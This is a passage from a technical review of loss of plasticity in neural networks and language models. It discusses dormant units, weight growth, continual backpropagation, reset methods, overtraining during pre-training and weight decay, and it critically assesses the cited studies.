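Unlike a network that learns to classify photographs, an agent influences what data it gets next, because its behaviour determines the situations it meets, as Meinert and colleagues point out. Before the ant can walk, its data come from stumbling near the starting point. Once it can walk, they come from moving at speed, where different movements matter. If it starts to fall over again, the data change back. Old experience would soften these changes, but PPO keeps much less of it than the agents with large replay buffers.

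The right answers change too. Many agents learn to predict their future reward, and the target for this prediction is

reward now + discount × the network's own prediction for the next situation

Suppose the reward is 1 at every step, the discount is 0.9 and the network starts by predicting 0. The first target is 1. Once the network learns this, the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, then 2.71, and so on towards 10, so the network has to learn a new target for the same input each time. Lyle and colleagues (2023) noted that the targets change even if the agent's behaviour and inputs stay the same.

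The growth of the targets may do harm by itself. In the 2024 experiments, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on random numbers with a constant added, then gave them new random numbers to learn. The larger the constant had been, the worse the networks learned the new numbers, even though the first task never changed during training.

### Dormant units

The data explain why a network's weights have to keep moving, but not why this movement leaves the network unable to learn. Researchers suspect several causes. The most visible is dormant units, whose output is near zero for almost every input.

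The most common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a unit might output max(0, x − 0.5) for inputs x between 0 and 1. If one oversized update changes the 0.5 to 3, the output is zero for every x. Small changes to the weights leave it at zero, so the slope is zero and gradient descent stops updating the weights of this "dead" unit unless its inputs change.

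Sokar and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser definition. They divide a unit's average activity by the average for its layer, and call the unit dormant if the result is at or below a threshold. A unit with an average activity of 0.02 in a layer that averages 0.5 scores 0.04, so it is dormant at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.01. They tracked DQN, an agent that learns Atari games with a large replay buffer, and found that the share of dormant units rose steadily during training. In Dohare's shuffled digits, up to 25 percent of units were dead after 800 tasks at one learning rate. In the ant's network, most units became dormant.

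In the 2024 experiments, Lyle and colleagues saw the number of dead units jump in a brief phase just after the labels changed, and training was stable afterwards. When the labels change, a network that was confident about the old ones is wrong about most of its examples. The resulting slopes are large, and many of them push a unit's weighted sum downwards for all its inputs at once.

Adam, the version of gradient descent that most agents use, can make the jump worse. It scales each weight's step by a running average of the slopes divided by the square root of a running average of the squared slopes. By default, the first average has an α of 0.1 and the second an α of 0.001. If a weight's slope has been 0.01 for a long time and jumps to 1, the first average catches up within a few dozen steps, while the second takes thousands. A dozen steps after the jump, the ratio has risen from its normal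 value of 1 to about 6.6, and the weight moves that many times as far as usual. With the same α for both averages, the ratio can never exceed 1, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. When Dohare and colleagues used the same α for both in training the ant, the decline came later and was less severe, but it still happened.

Dead units don't fully explain the loss of plasticity, because Lyle and colleagues found in 2023 that networks often lose it without them. A unit can also have the opposite defect and always be on. For example, if x stays between 0 and 1, a unit that computes max(0, x + 3) always outputs x + 3. Slopes pass through it normally, but it has become linear, and a network with too many such units can represent little more than a linear network can.

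### Growing weights and a shrinking learning rate

In Dohare's experiments, the average size of the weights rose steadily as plasticity fell. Large weights tend to make the loss landscape much steeper in some directions than in others. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, because the learning rate times the steepness has to stay below 2. If the steepest direction has a steepness of 100 and the shallowest 1, the learning rate can be at most 0.02, and each step removes at most 2 percent of the error in the shallow direction. If the steepest direction's steepness grows to 10,000, each step removes at most 0.02 percent of that error.

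Weight growth causes a different problem in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. As with warm starts, such a network's effective learning rate is inversely proportional to the squared size of its weights. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* that growing weights therefore act as an unintended learning-rate schedule, which can bring the effective rate near zero too soon.

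How soon can be estimated. Since making the weights longer does not change the output, the slope is always at right angles to them. A step at right angles makes them longer, by Pythagoras' theorem:

new size² = old size² + step²

As the weights grow, the slopes shrink in proportion, so the steps get smaller. For plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, the square of the weights' size grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, provided the slopes do not change for other reasons. After a million steps, the effective learning rate is a tenth of what it was after 10,000. This decline is slower than under the 1/t rule for the cold store, but it also makes the network slower to adapt to change.

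The paper's remedy, Normalize-and-Project, rescales the weights to a fixed length during training so that the effective learning rate stays constant. It made networks more robust on artificial tests of plasticity and on Atari games, whether they learned a single game or several in sequence. However, the paper's explanation does not cover every case, because the network in the main Continual ImageNet test lost plasticity without having any normalisation layers.

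### Units that duplicate each other

The units in a network with random weights respond to different things, and training tends to make them more alike. To measure this, Dohare and colleagues record a layer's outputs for many inputs and use a standard decomposition to split them into independent patterns, each with a strength. The stable rank is the number of patterns needed to account for more than 99 percent of the total strength. If four patterns have strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the stable rank is four. If the strengths are 90, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is two.

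Gradient descent has trouble separating units that have become copies of each other. If two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they also have the same slopes, so every update changes them identically and they remain copies. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, analyse such copies and frozen units as traps that gradient descent enters and cannot leave.

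### Which explanations failed

Dohare and colleagues ran several common training methods on the shuffled digits and tracked three of the suspected causes. They measured diversity by effective rank, which is closely related to stable rank. The methods included an L2 penalty, which adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the loss; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and online normalisation, which rescales each layer's signals.

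| Method | Weights | Dead units | Diversity of units | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Keep growing | Keep increasing | Falls | Falls steadily |
| L2 penalty | Stop growing | Keep increasing | Lowest of the first three rows and shrink and perturb | Falls less |
| Shrink and perturb | Stop growing | Fewer | Lower than with plain gradient descent | Hardly falls |
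| Dropout | Like plain gradient descent | Like plain gradient descent | Like plain gradient descent | Falls more |
| Adam | Like plain gradient descent | About 60 percent | Drops sharply early on | Collapses |
| Online normalisation | Not stated | Fewer at first, more later | Higher at first, lower later | Better at first, then falls faster |

None of the three measures matches the loss of plasticity across all the methods. Shrink and perturb almost eliminated the loss even though its units were less diverse than those of plain gradient descent, so low diversity alone does not cause it. Dropout left all three measures unchanged and made the loss worse, so something else must matter too. Weight size is the closest match, because every method that kept the weights small also reduced the loss. But Adam's weights were about as large as those of plain gradient descent, and its accuracy was much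 worse.

Lyle and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. They tested weight size, the variety of a network's internal signals and the number of dead units as explanations, and could not attribute the loss of plasticity to any one of them. They found better evidence that it depends on the shape of the loss landscape around the trained weights when a new task begins. Prakash, He and colleagues describe one way this happens in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. Just before a network fails on a new task, most directions in the landscape go flat, which leaves gradient descent little slope to follow.

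In 2024 Lyle and colleagues argued that networks lose plasticity through several independent mechanisms, and that blocking one does not stop the others. They combined the best treatment for each. Layer normalisation together with a penalty on large weights left negligible loss of plasticity in a variety of artificial tests, and it also helped on Atari games. The combination makes sense because the penalty limits weight growth, which would otherwise lower the effective learning rate.

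### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues propose their own remedy, an algorithm called continual backpropagation. They reason that a new network is plastic because it starts with small, random, varied weights. Ordinary training provides such weights only at the start, so continual backpropagation keeps reintroducing them by resetting a few of the least useful units as training goes on.

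It needs a measure of usefulness, called utility, which is a running average with an α of 0.01:

utility ← 0.99 × utility + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

The vertical bars mean that minus signs are dropped. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1 contributes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A dead unit contributes nothing, so its utility drifts to zero. After each ordinary step of gradient descent, the program does the following in every hidden layer:

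1. It adds 1 to the age of each unit and updates its utility.
2. It counts the units older than a set age, the maturity threshold, and multiplies the count by a small number, the replacement rate. It adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds 1, it picks the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the total.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, drawn as they were at the start of training, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The unit's age and utility also go back to zero.

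The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so at first it has no effect on the network's answers. Gradient descent can still change those weights because their gradients depend on the unit's output, which is no longer stuck at zero. Once they have changed, the incoming weights begin to learn too. But outgoing weights of zero also give the unit the lowest possible utility, so without the maturity threshold the program would replace it again immediately.

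In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the replacement rate was 10⁻⁵ and the last hidden layer had 512 units, so the program replaced one unit in that layer about every 200 updates (512 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.00512 per update). With only five classes, a pass through the data takes 25 updates, so it replaced one unit every eight passes. With 100 classes, a pass takes 500 updates, so it replaced two or three units per pass. Over the whole run of roughly one million updates, it made about 5,400 replacements, ten times the number of units in the layer.

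Continual backpropagation did best on Continual ImageNet and completely eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100, ending at 76 percent accuracy with 100 classes. For the ant, the team combined it with a small L2 penalty because the algorithm alone was too sensitive to its settings. The resulting agent lost little or no plasticity when the friction changed, and with constant friction it kept improving throughout.

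A network that starts from random weights at every task is a harder baseline to beat. On Continual ImageNet, continual backpropagation reached only slightly better final accuracy than this fresh network, but it learned faster. On the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, compared with 125 for the fresh network. An engineer who knows when the task changes and has plenty of computing power could simply start again. That would not work for the ant, which would have to relearn how to walk with almost no stored experience to learn from.

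### Does learning need a random component?

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough for sustained learning, which also needs a random component that does not come from the gradient. Their own results on Continual ImageNet are a problem for this claim, because a network trained with gradient descent and an L2 penalty kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks.

An L2 penalty adds no randomness. Its gradient is proportional to the weight, so it shrinks every weight by a fixed percentage at each step, and training is still gradient descent on a slightly different loss. The only other intervention in that test was to reset the output weights to zero rather than to random values. So on this problem, keeping the weights small was enough without adding randomness.

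The claim holds up better in other experiments. On the shuffled digits, the penalty slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The CIFAR-100 network fell behind even though it already had a penalty, set to the best of three strengths. The ant avoided a decline only with a penalty so strong that it learned a mediocre way of walking. A two-legged robot's performance declined somewhat even with the penalty.

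A penalty that shrinks all of a dead ReLU unit's weights by the same percentage cannot revive the unit, because a weighted sum that was negative stays negative. Small weights can make units less likely to die, but reviving dead units takes something else, such as resetting them to random weights. In *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Farias and Jozefiak (2025) argue that resets are necessary, based on a mathematical analysis of a single ReLU whose targets an adversary chooses. This is a worst case, and ordinary tasks may never come near it.

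*Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether randomness matters, by resetting individual weights. Each weight's score is the weight multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. At regular intervals the program replaces the lowest-scoring weights. On 1,000 shuffles of the digits, the network kept its plasticity when the replacements were random and lost some of it when they were zero. Randomness therefore mattered within this method, but a plain L2 penalty also kept accuracy nearly flat in the same experiment.

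*Forager* (2026) is a small test environment for agents that learn continually and see only part of their surroundings. With PPO, a penalty for moving away from the network's original random weights prevented the loss of plasticity completely, while an L2 penalty and shrink-and-perturb prevented most of it. Pulling weights back toward their starting values restores their original variety without adding new randomness, and it can revive a dead unit if the unit was active at the start. EWC uses the same kind of penalty for the opposite purpose, to preserve what the network has learned, so it ties the weights to their values after the previous task instead of before the first.

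The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper's. Plain gradient descent is not enough to sustain learning when tasks keep changing abruptly. Training also needs a method that keeps the weights small and the units varied, and random resets are one reliable option.

### How the remedies compare

Which remedy works best depends on the network and the learning problem. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested a range of methods on agents that, like PPO, learn from their own current behaviour. Several methods that had worked elsewhere failed, and some did worse than no treatment. A group that they call "regenerative" helped consistently, including on Procgen. In *Forager*, DQN had only mild plasticity loss without the remedies, which mostly helped it adapt faster after a change of task. All the agents there used layer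 normalisation, so we can't tell from this test how the remedies would work without it.

Methods that reset units also differ in how they choose which units to reset. ReDo, the method associated with Sokar's work on dormant units, resets every unit whose activity is below a threshold, so the number of resets varies. In a preliminary test on the ant, Dohare and colleagues found that ReDo with an L2 penalty did worse than the penalty alone. Farias and Jozefiak's method resets a unit when the evidence suggests it has effectively stopped firing. They report that it beat its competitors on a range of tasks and was much less sensitive to its settings.

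Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suspected that resetting whole units would do harm in small networks, which have none to spare. In a layer of ten units, each reset removes a tenth of the layer. They compared the two approaches on shuffled digits, tuning each method separately for each network:

| Units per layer | Layer normalisation | Resetting units | Resetting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | Stable | Stable |
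| 100 | Yes | Continual backpropagation lost plasticity, ReDo was stable at best but less accurate | Stable |
| 10 | No | Fell after a few tasks, then levelled off | Stable |
| 10 | Yes | Fell steeply | Stable |

Resetting weights was at least as good as an L2 penalty in three of the four networks. The rows with layer normalisation matter most in practice because transformers use it. They also show that layer normalisation alone does not stop a network from losing the ability to learn.

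The same team then tried a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies pictures, on the growing CIFAR-100 problem. After 20 stages it was almost 10 percent less accurate than a network trained from scratch. Much of this came from one detail. Layer normalisation multiplies its result by a learned scale, and during the continual training this scale shrank drastically, which also shrank the slopes passing back through the layer. The researchers rewrote the scale as 1 plus a learned number, and the gap fell to 4 percent. (They trained with an L2 penalty, which pulls a learned number towards zero. In the original form, that would switch the layer off, and in the new one it returns the scale to 1.)

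No reset method helped without this change. With it, resetting weights narrowed but did not close the remaining gap. Continual backpropagation and ReDo did about as well until the last stage, when training became unstable. Both reset only the units between fully connected layers, because nobody had yet extended them to attention layers, which make up much of a transformer. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning*, also note that most research on the causes of plasticity loss has used simpler and more uniform networks. Transformers trained on text have to be tested separately.

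### Lost plasticity does not buy better memory

Freezing a network's weights preserves what it has learned but stops it from learning more, which is the trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma suggests. A network that has lost its plasticity through long training can also forget what it learned earlier, because its weights keep changing. A unit that dies outputs zero for old inputs as well as new ones, so it no longer contributes to earlier answers. The ant on the constant floor lost both its way of walking and the ability to learn another.

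Restoring plasticity does not protect memory either. Continual backpropagation scores each unit by a running average of its contributions on the current data. The weight of each contribution shrinks by 1 percent per update, so less than 1 percent of it is left after 500 updates. If the post office used this method, a unit that helped to read American 7s but not German ones would soon score low on German mail, and the program would reset it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues think that reset methods probably make forgetting worse.

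Dohare's team suggests a longer-term measure of utility that accounts for which units were useful in the past. Hernandez-Garcia's team suggests also calculating utility on examples from earlier tasks and combining the resets with replay. Neither team had tested its idea. On CIFAR-100, the network's accuracy on a class did not depend on when that class was added, but every class stayed in the training data until the end.

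## Language models that become harder to adapt as pre-training goes on

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous amount of ordinary text, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. A well-known guideline from 2022 is to pre-train on about 20 tokens per weight, but developers now go far beyond it. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight. Small models are cheap to run, so the extra training can be worthwhile.

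This practice assumes that a better pre-trained model is also a better starting point for fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases where the better pre-trained model was a worse starting point.

### A model that peaked too early

The developers of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, published checkpoints saved at different points in pre-training. Springer and colleagues took six of these, trained on 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each on 180,000 instructions with responses. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one that gave the best instruction-following score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a larger language model picks the better of the model's answer and a reference model's answer. They also gave the models general tests, such as the science questions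 in ARC.

Before fine-tuning, the model improved with every extra stretch of pre-training. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse on AlpacaEval and 2 percent worse on ARC than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It performed about as well as the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

The name is stronger than this evidence warrants. The drop is small, all the checkpoints come from a single pre-training run, and only the last of the six lies beyond the peak. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but this doesn't contradict the finding, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per weight, and OLMo-1B had been trained on roughly 2,000 per weight when it peaked.

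### The same test with the learning rate controlled

OLMo-1B's learning rate also fell during pre-training, so the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion tokens was saved when the rate was still higher than at the end. The decline in adaptability might therefore be due to the schedule rather than the number of tokens.

To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own small models from scratch, with 15, 30 and 90 million weights. They used budgets of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens and gave each run its own cosine schedule, so that every model finished with a learning rate of zero. For the 30-million-weight model, these budgets equal about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight.

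They measured how well each model kept its original knowledge by its perplexity on web text it had not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

Their simplest test involved no fine-tuning at all. They added random noise to the weights, scaled to the size that each layer's weights had at the start of training, and measured the rise in perplexity. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained on more tokens. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. Meanwhile the undamaged model kept improving, but by less and less. Invented numbers show how the two trends combine:

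| Tokens (billions) | Perplexity before noise | Damage from noise | Perplexity after noise | Perplexity with half the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 42 | 41 |
| 8 | 34 | 3 | 37 | 35.5 |
| 16 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 32.5 |
| 32 | 28 | 8 | 36 | 32 |
| 64 | 27 | 12 | 39 | 33 |

As pre-training goes on, perplexity after noise falls and then rises in a U-shaped curve. Halving the damage moves the lowest point from 16 billion to 32 billion tokens. The real models followed the same pattern, and with less noise they could train for longer before their perplexity after noise began to rise.

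Fine-tuning changes the weights less randomly than noise does, but it gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ten datasets, including mathematics problems, computer code and film reviews to classify. With a fixed learning rate, models that had been pre-trained for longer again lost more of their original knowledge, even though fine-tuning moved the weights of short- and long-trained models about equally far.

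Engineers normally choose the learning rate that works best on the new task, which can hide or remove the problem. Smaller steps compensate for a longer-trained model's greater sensitivity, but the model suffers if it needs steps as large as before to learn the task. With the rate tuned this way, results for six of the datasets were mixed. On four of them, too much pre-training eventually increased the damage to the original knowledge by more than it had improved the model. It eventually made the model worse at the new task on only two.

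### Why there is more to break

Springer and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough for exact calculation and similar to the one used to study critical periods. The strength of each feature is the product of two weights. Such a network learns its features one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

Suppose the network has learned a feature of strength 9 as the product of two weights of 3. Adding 0.1 to one weight changes the product to 3.1 × 3 = 9.3, an error of 0.3. For a feature the network has not learned yet, both weights are near zero, so the same change causes almost no error (0.1 × 0 = 0). Noise can therefore damage more features as the network learns more of them.

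Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the loss by σ². If each layer is a d-by-d table of weights, and the noise on each weight has variance γ², the noise adds about 2dγ²σ to the loss once the feature is there. The net effect of learning it is

change in loss after noise = (2dγ² − σ) × σ

If 2dγ² = 2 and the features have strengths 5, 3 and 1, learning them changes the noisy loss by −15, −3 and +1. The third feature would have improved the network slightly without noise, but with noise it makes the network worse. The network learns the strongest features first, so any later ones also do harm.

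The analysis assumes that the new task used for fine-tuning has the same features as the original task, but at different strengths. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the original task and 3 in the new one. If pre-training stops before the network learns this feature, its two weights are zero, and gradient descent cannot change either because the slope for each is proportional to the other. The squared error on this feature is then 1 on the original task and 9 on the new one. If pre-training continues until the network learns the feature, fine-tuning moves its strength from 1 to 3, and the error becomes 4 on the original task and 0 on the new one.

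So in this model longer pre-training makes the fine-tuned network worse at the old task and better at the new one. The old task suffers only if the new strength is more than twice the old one. Springer and colleagues prove that the decline is inevitable if, for every feature beyond a certain point, the new strength is large enough relative to the old one. If the two tasks are similar, more pre-training helps with both. A penalty on moving away from the pre-trained network delays the decline, but the network then learns the new task less well. In EWC, λ controls the same trade-off.

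### Too many tokens, or too low a learning rate?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, reproduce the decline but attribute it to the decay of the learning rate during pre-training rather than to the number of tokens alone.

They argue that a high learning rate keeps the weights out of the steepest valleys of the loss landscape, because the learning rate times the steepness has to stay below 2. As the rate falls, the weights can settle in steeper valleys, where a later step of the same size does more damage. If this is right, the controlled runs did not fully remove the confound. Every run ended at a rate of zero, but a cosine schedule spends about the last fifth of its decay below a tenth of the maximum rate, so the run with 128 billion tokens took 32 times as many steps at these low rates as the run with 4 billion.

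Rofin and colleagues estimated the steepness of five models at different stages of pre-training by adding noise to their weights and measuring how much their predictions changed, a method close to the noise test for progressive sensitivity. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had trained at a constant learning rate before it decayed. Their sensitivity stayed flat while the rate was constant, regardless of how many tokens they had trained on, and rose sharply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

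This is good evidence that the schedule matters, because the developers chose when the decay began. It also fits the earlier finding that leaving out the decay improves later training on particular tasks. But it rests on two models, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. Springer and colleagues had also considered steepness and found that it was not enough, because large changes to the weights raised the loss well above what the steepness at the starting point predicted.

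Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, changed the fine-tuning instead. They used OLMo-1B checkpoints again and fine-tuned them on two sets of instructions. With ordinary fine-tuning, they too found that performance fell as pre-training went on. They then tried a gradual switch between the two stages:

loss = (1 − α) × pre-training loss + α × fine-tuning loss

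Here α rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the first part of fine-tuning. With this change, extra pre-training no longer hurt and sometimes helped. The longest-trained checkpoint got the best score of all on one of the instruction sets. Ordinary replay, which mixes in a fixed share of pre-training text throughout fine-tuning, also reduced the decline.

The extra pre-training had therefore not ruined the model as a starting point. The harm came from combining it with an abrupt change of training data. The remedy has the same practical limit as replay, since it requires the old training text. (In a separate test on photographs, the gradual switch also made the stability gap much smaller.)

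### Learning Vietnamese after many rounds of other languages

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the Vietnamese probe described earlier, in which a smaller area under the loss curve means faster learning, to look for a different problem. They trained models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in rotation. Each turn, or task, supplied 5 billion new tokens, so a full round took 40 billion. The longest runs lasted 48 rounds, or about 1.9 trillion tokens.

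The eight models had between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. The learning rate stayed constant after a warm-up, so the decay that Rofin and colleagues blame cannot explain the results. The researchers also reset Adam's running averages at every change of language, so averages carried over from the previous language cannot explain them either.

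The larger models at first learned Vietnamese more easily with each round, presumably because the other languages had taught them something useful. The area under the curve shrank by 0.5 percent for the model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5 percent for the largest. The trend later reversed, though the model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh round. The two smallest models got worse straight after the first round.

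To date the reversal more precisely, the researchers added probes within the rounds. The language a model had just seen affected the result, so they probed only after Chinese, German and Russian, which helped with Vietnamese about equally. They then averaged neighbouring results and took the lowest point as the onset of plasticity loss:

| Weights (millions) | 5 | 12 | 27 | 39 | 53 | 83 | 106 | 314 |
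|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset (tasks) | 6 | 6 | 16 | 18 | 54 | 54 | 62 | 118 |

A formula fitted to these points gives the onset T, in tasks, for a model with P weights:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

For a billion weights, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens at 5 billion tokens per task. For 7 billion weights, the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens. Doubling the size of a model delays the onset by about 77 percent, so larger models last longer, but not in proportion to their size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not prevent the loss of plasticity.

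They also point out that these figures are consistent with the OLMo results, in which a model with 1 billion weights declined after more than 2 trillion tokens and models with 7 billion weights did not.

### How much weight the formula can bear

A billion weights is about three times the size of the largest model in the experiment, and 7 billion is 22 times. Even within the measured range, the formula can be well off. It gives 32 tasks for the model with 53 million weights, which actually lasted 54. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also fitted three other kinds of formula, and the predictions for a billion weights, calculated here from their coefficients, are very different:

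| Formula | Typical error for a model left out of the fit | Predicted onset for a billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Power law (the one above) | 18 tasks | 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens |
| Straight line | 31 tasks | 372 tasks, or 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Straight line in the logarithm of P | 25 tasks | 127 tasks, or 0.6 trillion tokens |
| Exponential | 589 tasks | 4,009 tasks, or 20 trillion tokens |

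The power law did best at predicting models left out of the fit, which is a good reason to prefer it. The case for diminishing returns depends on its exponent being less than 1, and that is less certain. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so 1 is only 1.7 standard errors away from the estimate of 0.83. With eight data points, this is not enough to rule out an onset that grows in proportion to the number of weights. (The onset would still come eventually, but a larger model would lose nothing per weight.)

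The agreement with OLMo is also weak support, because any formula that placed the onset beyond 3 trillion tokens for a model with 7 billion weights would have passed that half of the test.

The effects are small. In the model with 5 million weights, the area under the Vietnamese curve was 1.7 percent larger after training on Russian than after training on English, a difference greater than the total improvement the 53-million-weight model made before its trend reversed. Moving from 5 million to 27 million weights cut the area by 12 percent. A model is best at learning Vietnamese at the onset, and it can stay better than it was at the start for a long time afterwards. The model with 27 million weights passed its onset after 80 billion tokens but took 320 billion to become slower at learning Vietnamese than it had been after the first round.

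### A fixed environment is not a protection

In the rotation, the language changes abruptly every 5 billion tokens, which rarely happens in real pre-training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, testing them on Vietnamese after every 5 billion tokens. All three eventually learned more slowly here too. The model with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens to fall below its first result, compared with 320 billion in the rotation. The abrupt changes therefore seem to have sped up the loss of plasticity, but they weren't necessary for it.

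This matters because most of the earlier evidence for loss of plasticity came from tasks that change suddenly. It is also the result to generalize most cautiously, because the largest model in the experiment had 27 million weights, and the 475 billion training tokens amount to about 17,000 per weight, roughly nine times the ratio for Llama-3-8B.

The researchers then looked inside the networks for the cause, mostly in the rotation experiment. The average size of the weights tended to grow, as in other studies. But in the model with 106 million weights, it shrank steadily between rounds 8 and 20, while the model was getting worse at learning Vietnamese. In the model with 53 million weights, it grew during the first seven rounds, while the model was still improving.

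Dormant units did not explain the loss of plasticity any better. They accumulated in both of these models, and more than 95 percent of the units in one layer of the smaller model became dormant. But the share of dormant units did not rise after round 5 in the model with 12 million weights, which lost the most plasticity of the three examined in detail.

The team also measured the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. A "lazy" head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, and a "collapsed" head puts nearly all of it on a few tokens. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-weight model and less common in the 106-million one. Lazy heads increased before the onset in the largest of the three models and after it in the smallest.

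No single measure tracked the loss of plasticity across models. Dohare and colleagues found the same for shuffled digits. The changes in the attention heads are worth studying further because plasticity researchers have rarely examined them, but these measurements cannot show whether the changes cause the loss of plasticity or only accompany it.

### Is it loss of plasticity in both cases?

Most of the OLMo evidence shows how much old ability a model loses in fine-tuning, while the Vietnamese probe shows how fast it learns something new.

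Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count the OLMo results as loss of plasticity under another name. Rofin and colleagues instead describe overtrained models as having become more plastic, because these models learn new features and forget old ones more readily.

If plasticity means the ability to learn from new data, the damage to existing abilities is a loss of stability. When the researchers taught OLMo-1B to handle images, longer pre-training kept improving its image score, but its scores on some general tests fell. The linear network behaves the same way. Fine-tuning after long pre-training causes more forgetting, though the model may still learn faster.

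A few results do look like a loss of plasticity. The overtrained OLMo-1B was worse at following instructions, the skill it had just trained on, and the small models eventually got worse at two of the six new tasks. But a model needs general knowledge to answer instructions well, so a lower score on AlpacaEval could come from forgetting as well as from poor learning.

The Vietnamese result fits the term much better, because a probe measures new learning and takes no account of forgetting.

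Researchers could examine how the two effects are related by training the saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Vietnamese for a fixed number of tokens, recording their learning curves and then testing them on English. If the later checkpoints learned Vietnamese as fast as the earlier ones but lost more of their English, overtraining would be purely a problem of stability. If they also learned more slowly, it would be a problem of plasticity too.

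### Stronger weight decay

AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use, has weight decay as its counterpart to the L2 penalty. At each step, AdamW multiplies each weight by (1 − learning rate × decay) in addition to making the usual update. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and the common default decay of 0.1, a weight loses 0.004 percent of its size per step. Without other updates, it would halve in about 17,000 steps, or about 1,700 with a decay of 1.0. The weights are therefore a running average of past updates, like the cold store's estimate, and stronger decay makes old updates fade sooner.

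Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, a different team from the one behind FIRE, pre-trained models with various amounts of decay and then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. The table shows which of the values they tried gave the lowest loss in pre-training and which gave the best results after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks:

| Model | Tokens per weight | Best decay for pre-training loss | Best decay for fine-tuning |
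|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every case, the best decay for fine-tuning was above the default of 0.1. The advantage persisted in the shorter-trained OLMo-2 model when Han and colleagues varied the pre-training learning rate, and when they varied the fine-tuning learning rate, batch size and decay.

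In the first four rows, stronger decay than the default also improved the pre-trained model, so part of the gain after fine-tuning may come from a better starting point. The last row is the clearest evidence for greater plasticity because there the stronger decay made the pre-trained model worse. The table below gives the figures for this model, with accuracy averaged over five tests of language and common sense before any fine-tuning.

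| Decay | Pre-training loss | Accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% |

A decay of 0.3 raised the loss by 0.5 percent, and the model still did noticeably better after fine-tuning. A decay of 1.0 raised it by 3.7 percent, equivalent to a perplexity about 10 percent higher, and that model beat the default after fine-tuning by a smaller margin. Han and colleagues write that weight decay does not seem to affect the pre-trained models' scores on the general tests. That is fair for the shorter runs, but a drop from 61 to 56 percent is meaningful. The comparison is also weaker because the model with a decay of 0.1 came from an earlier project, while the team trained the others itself.

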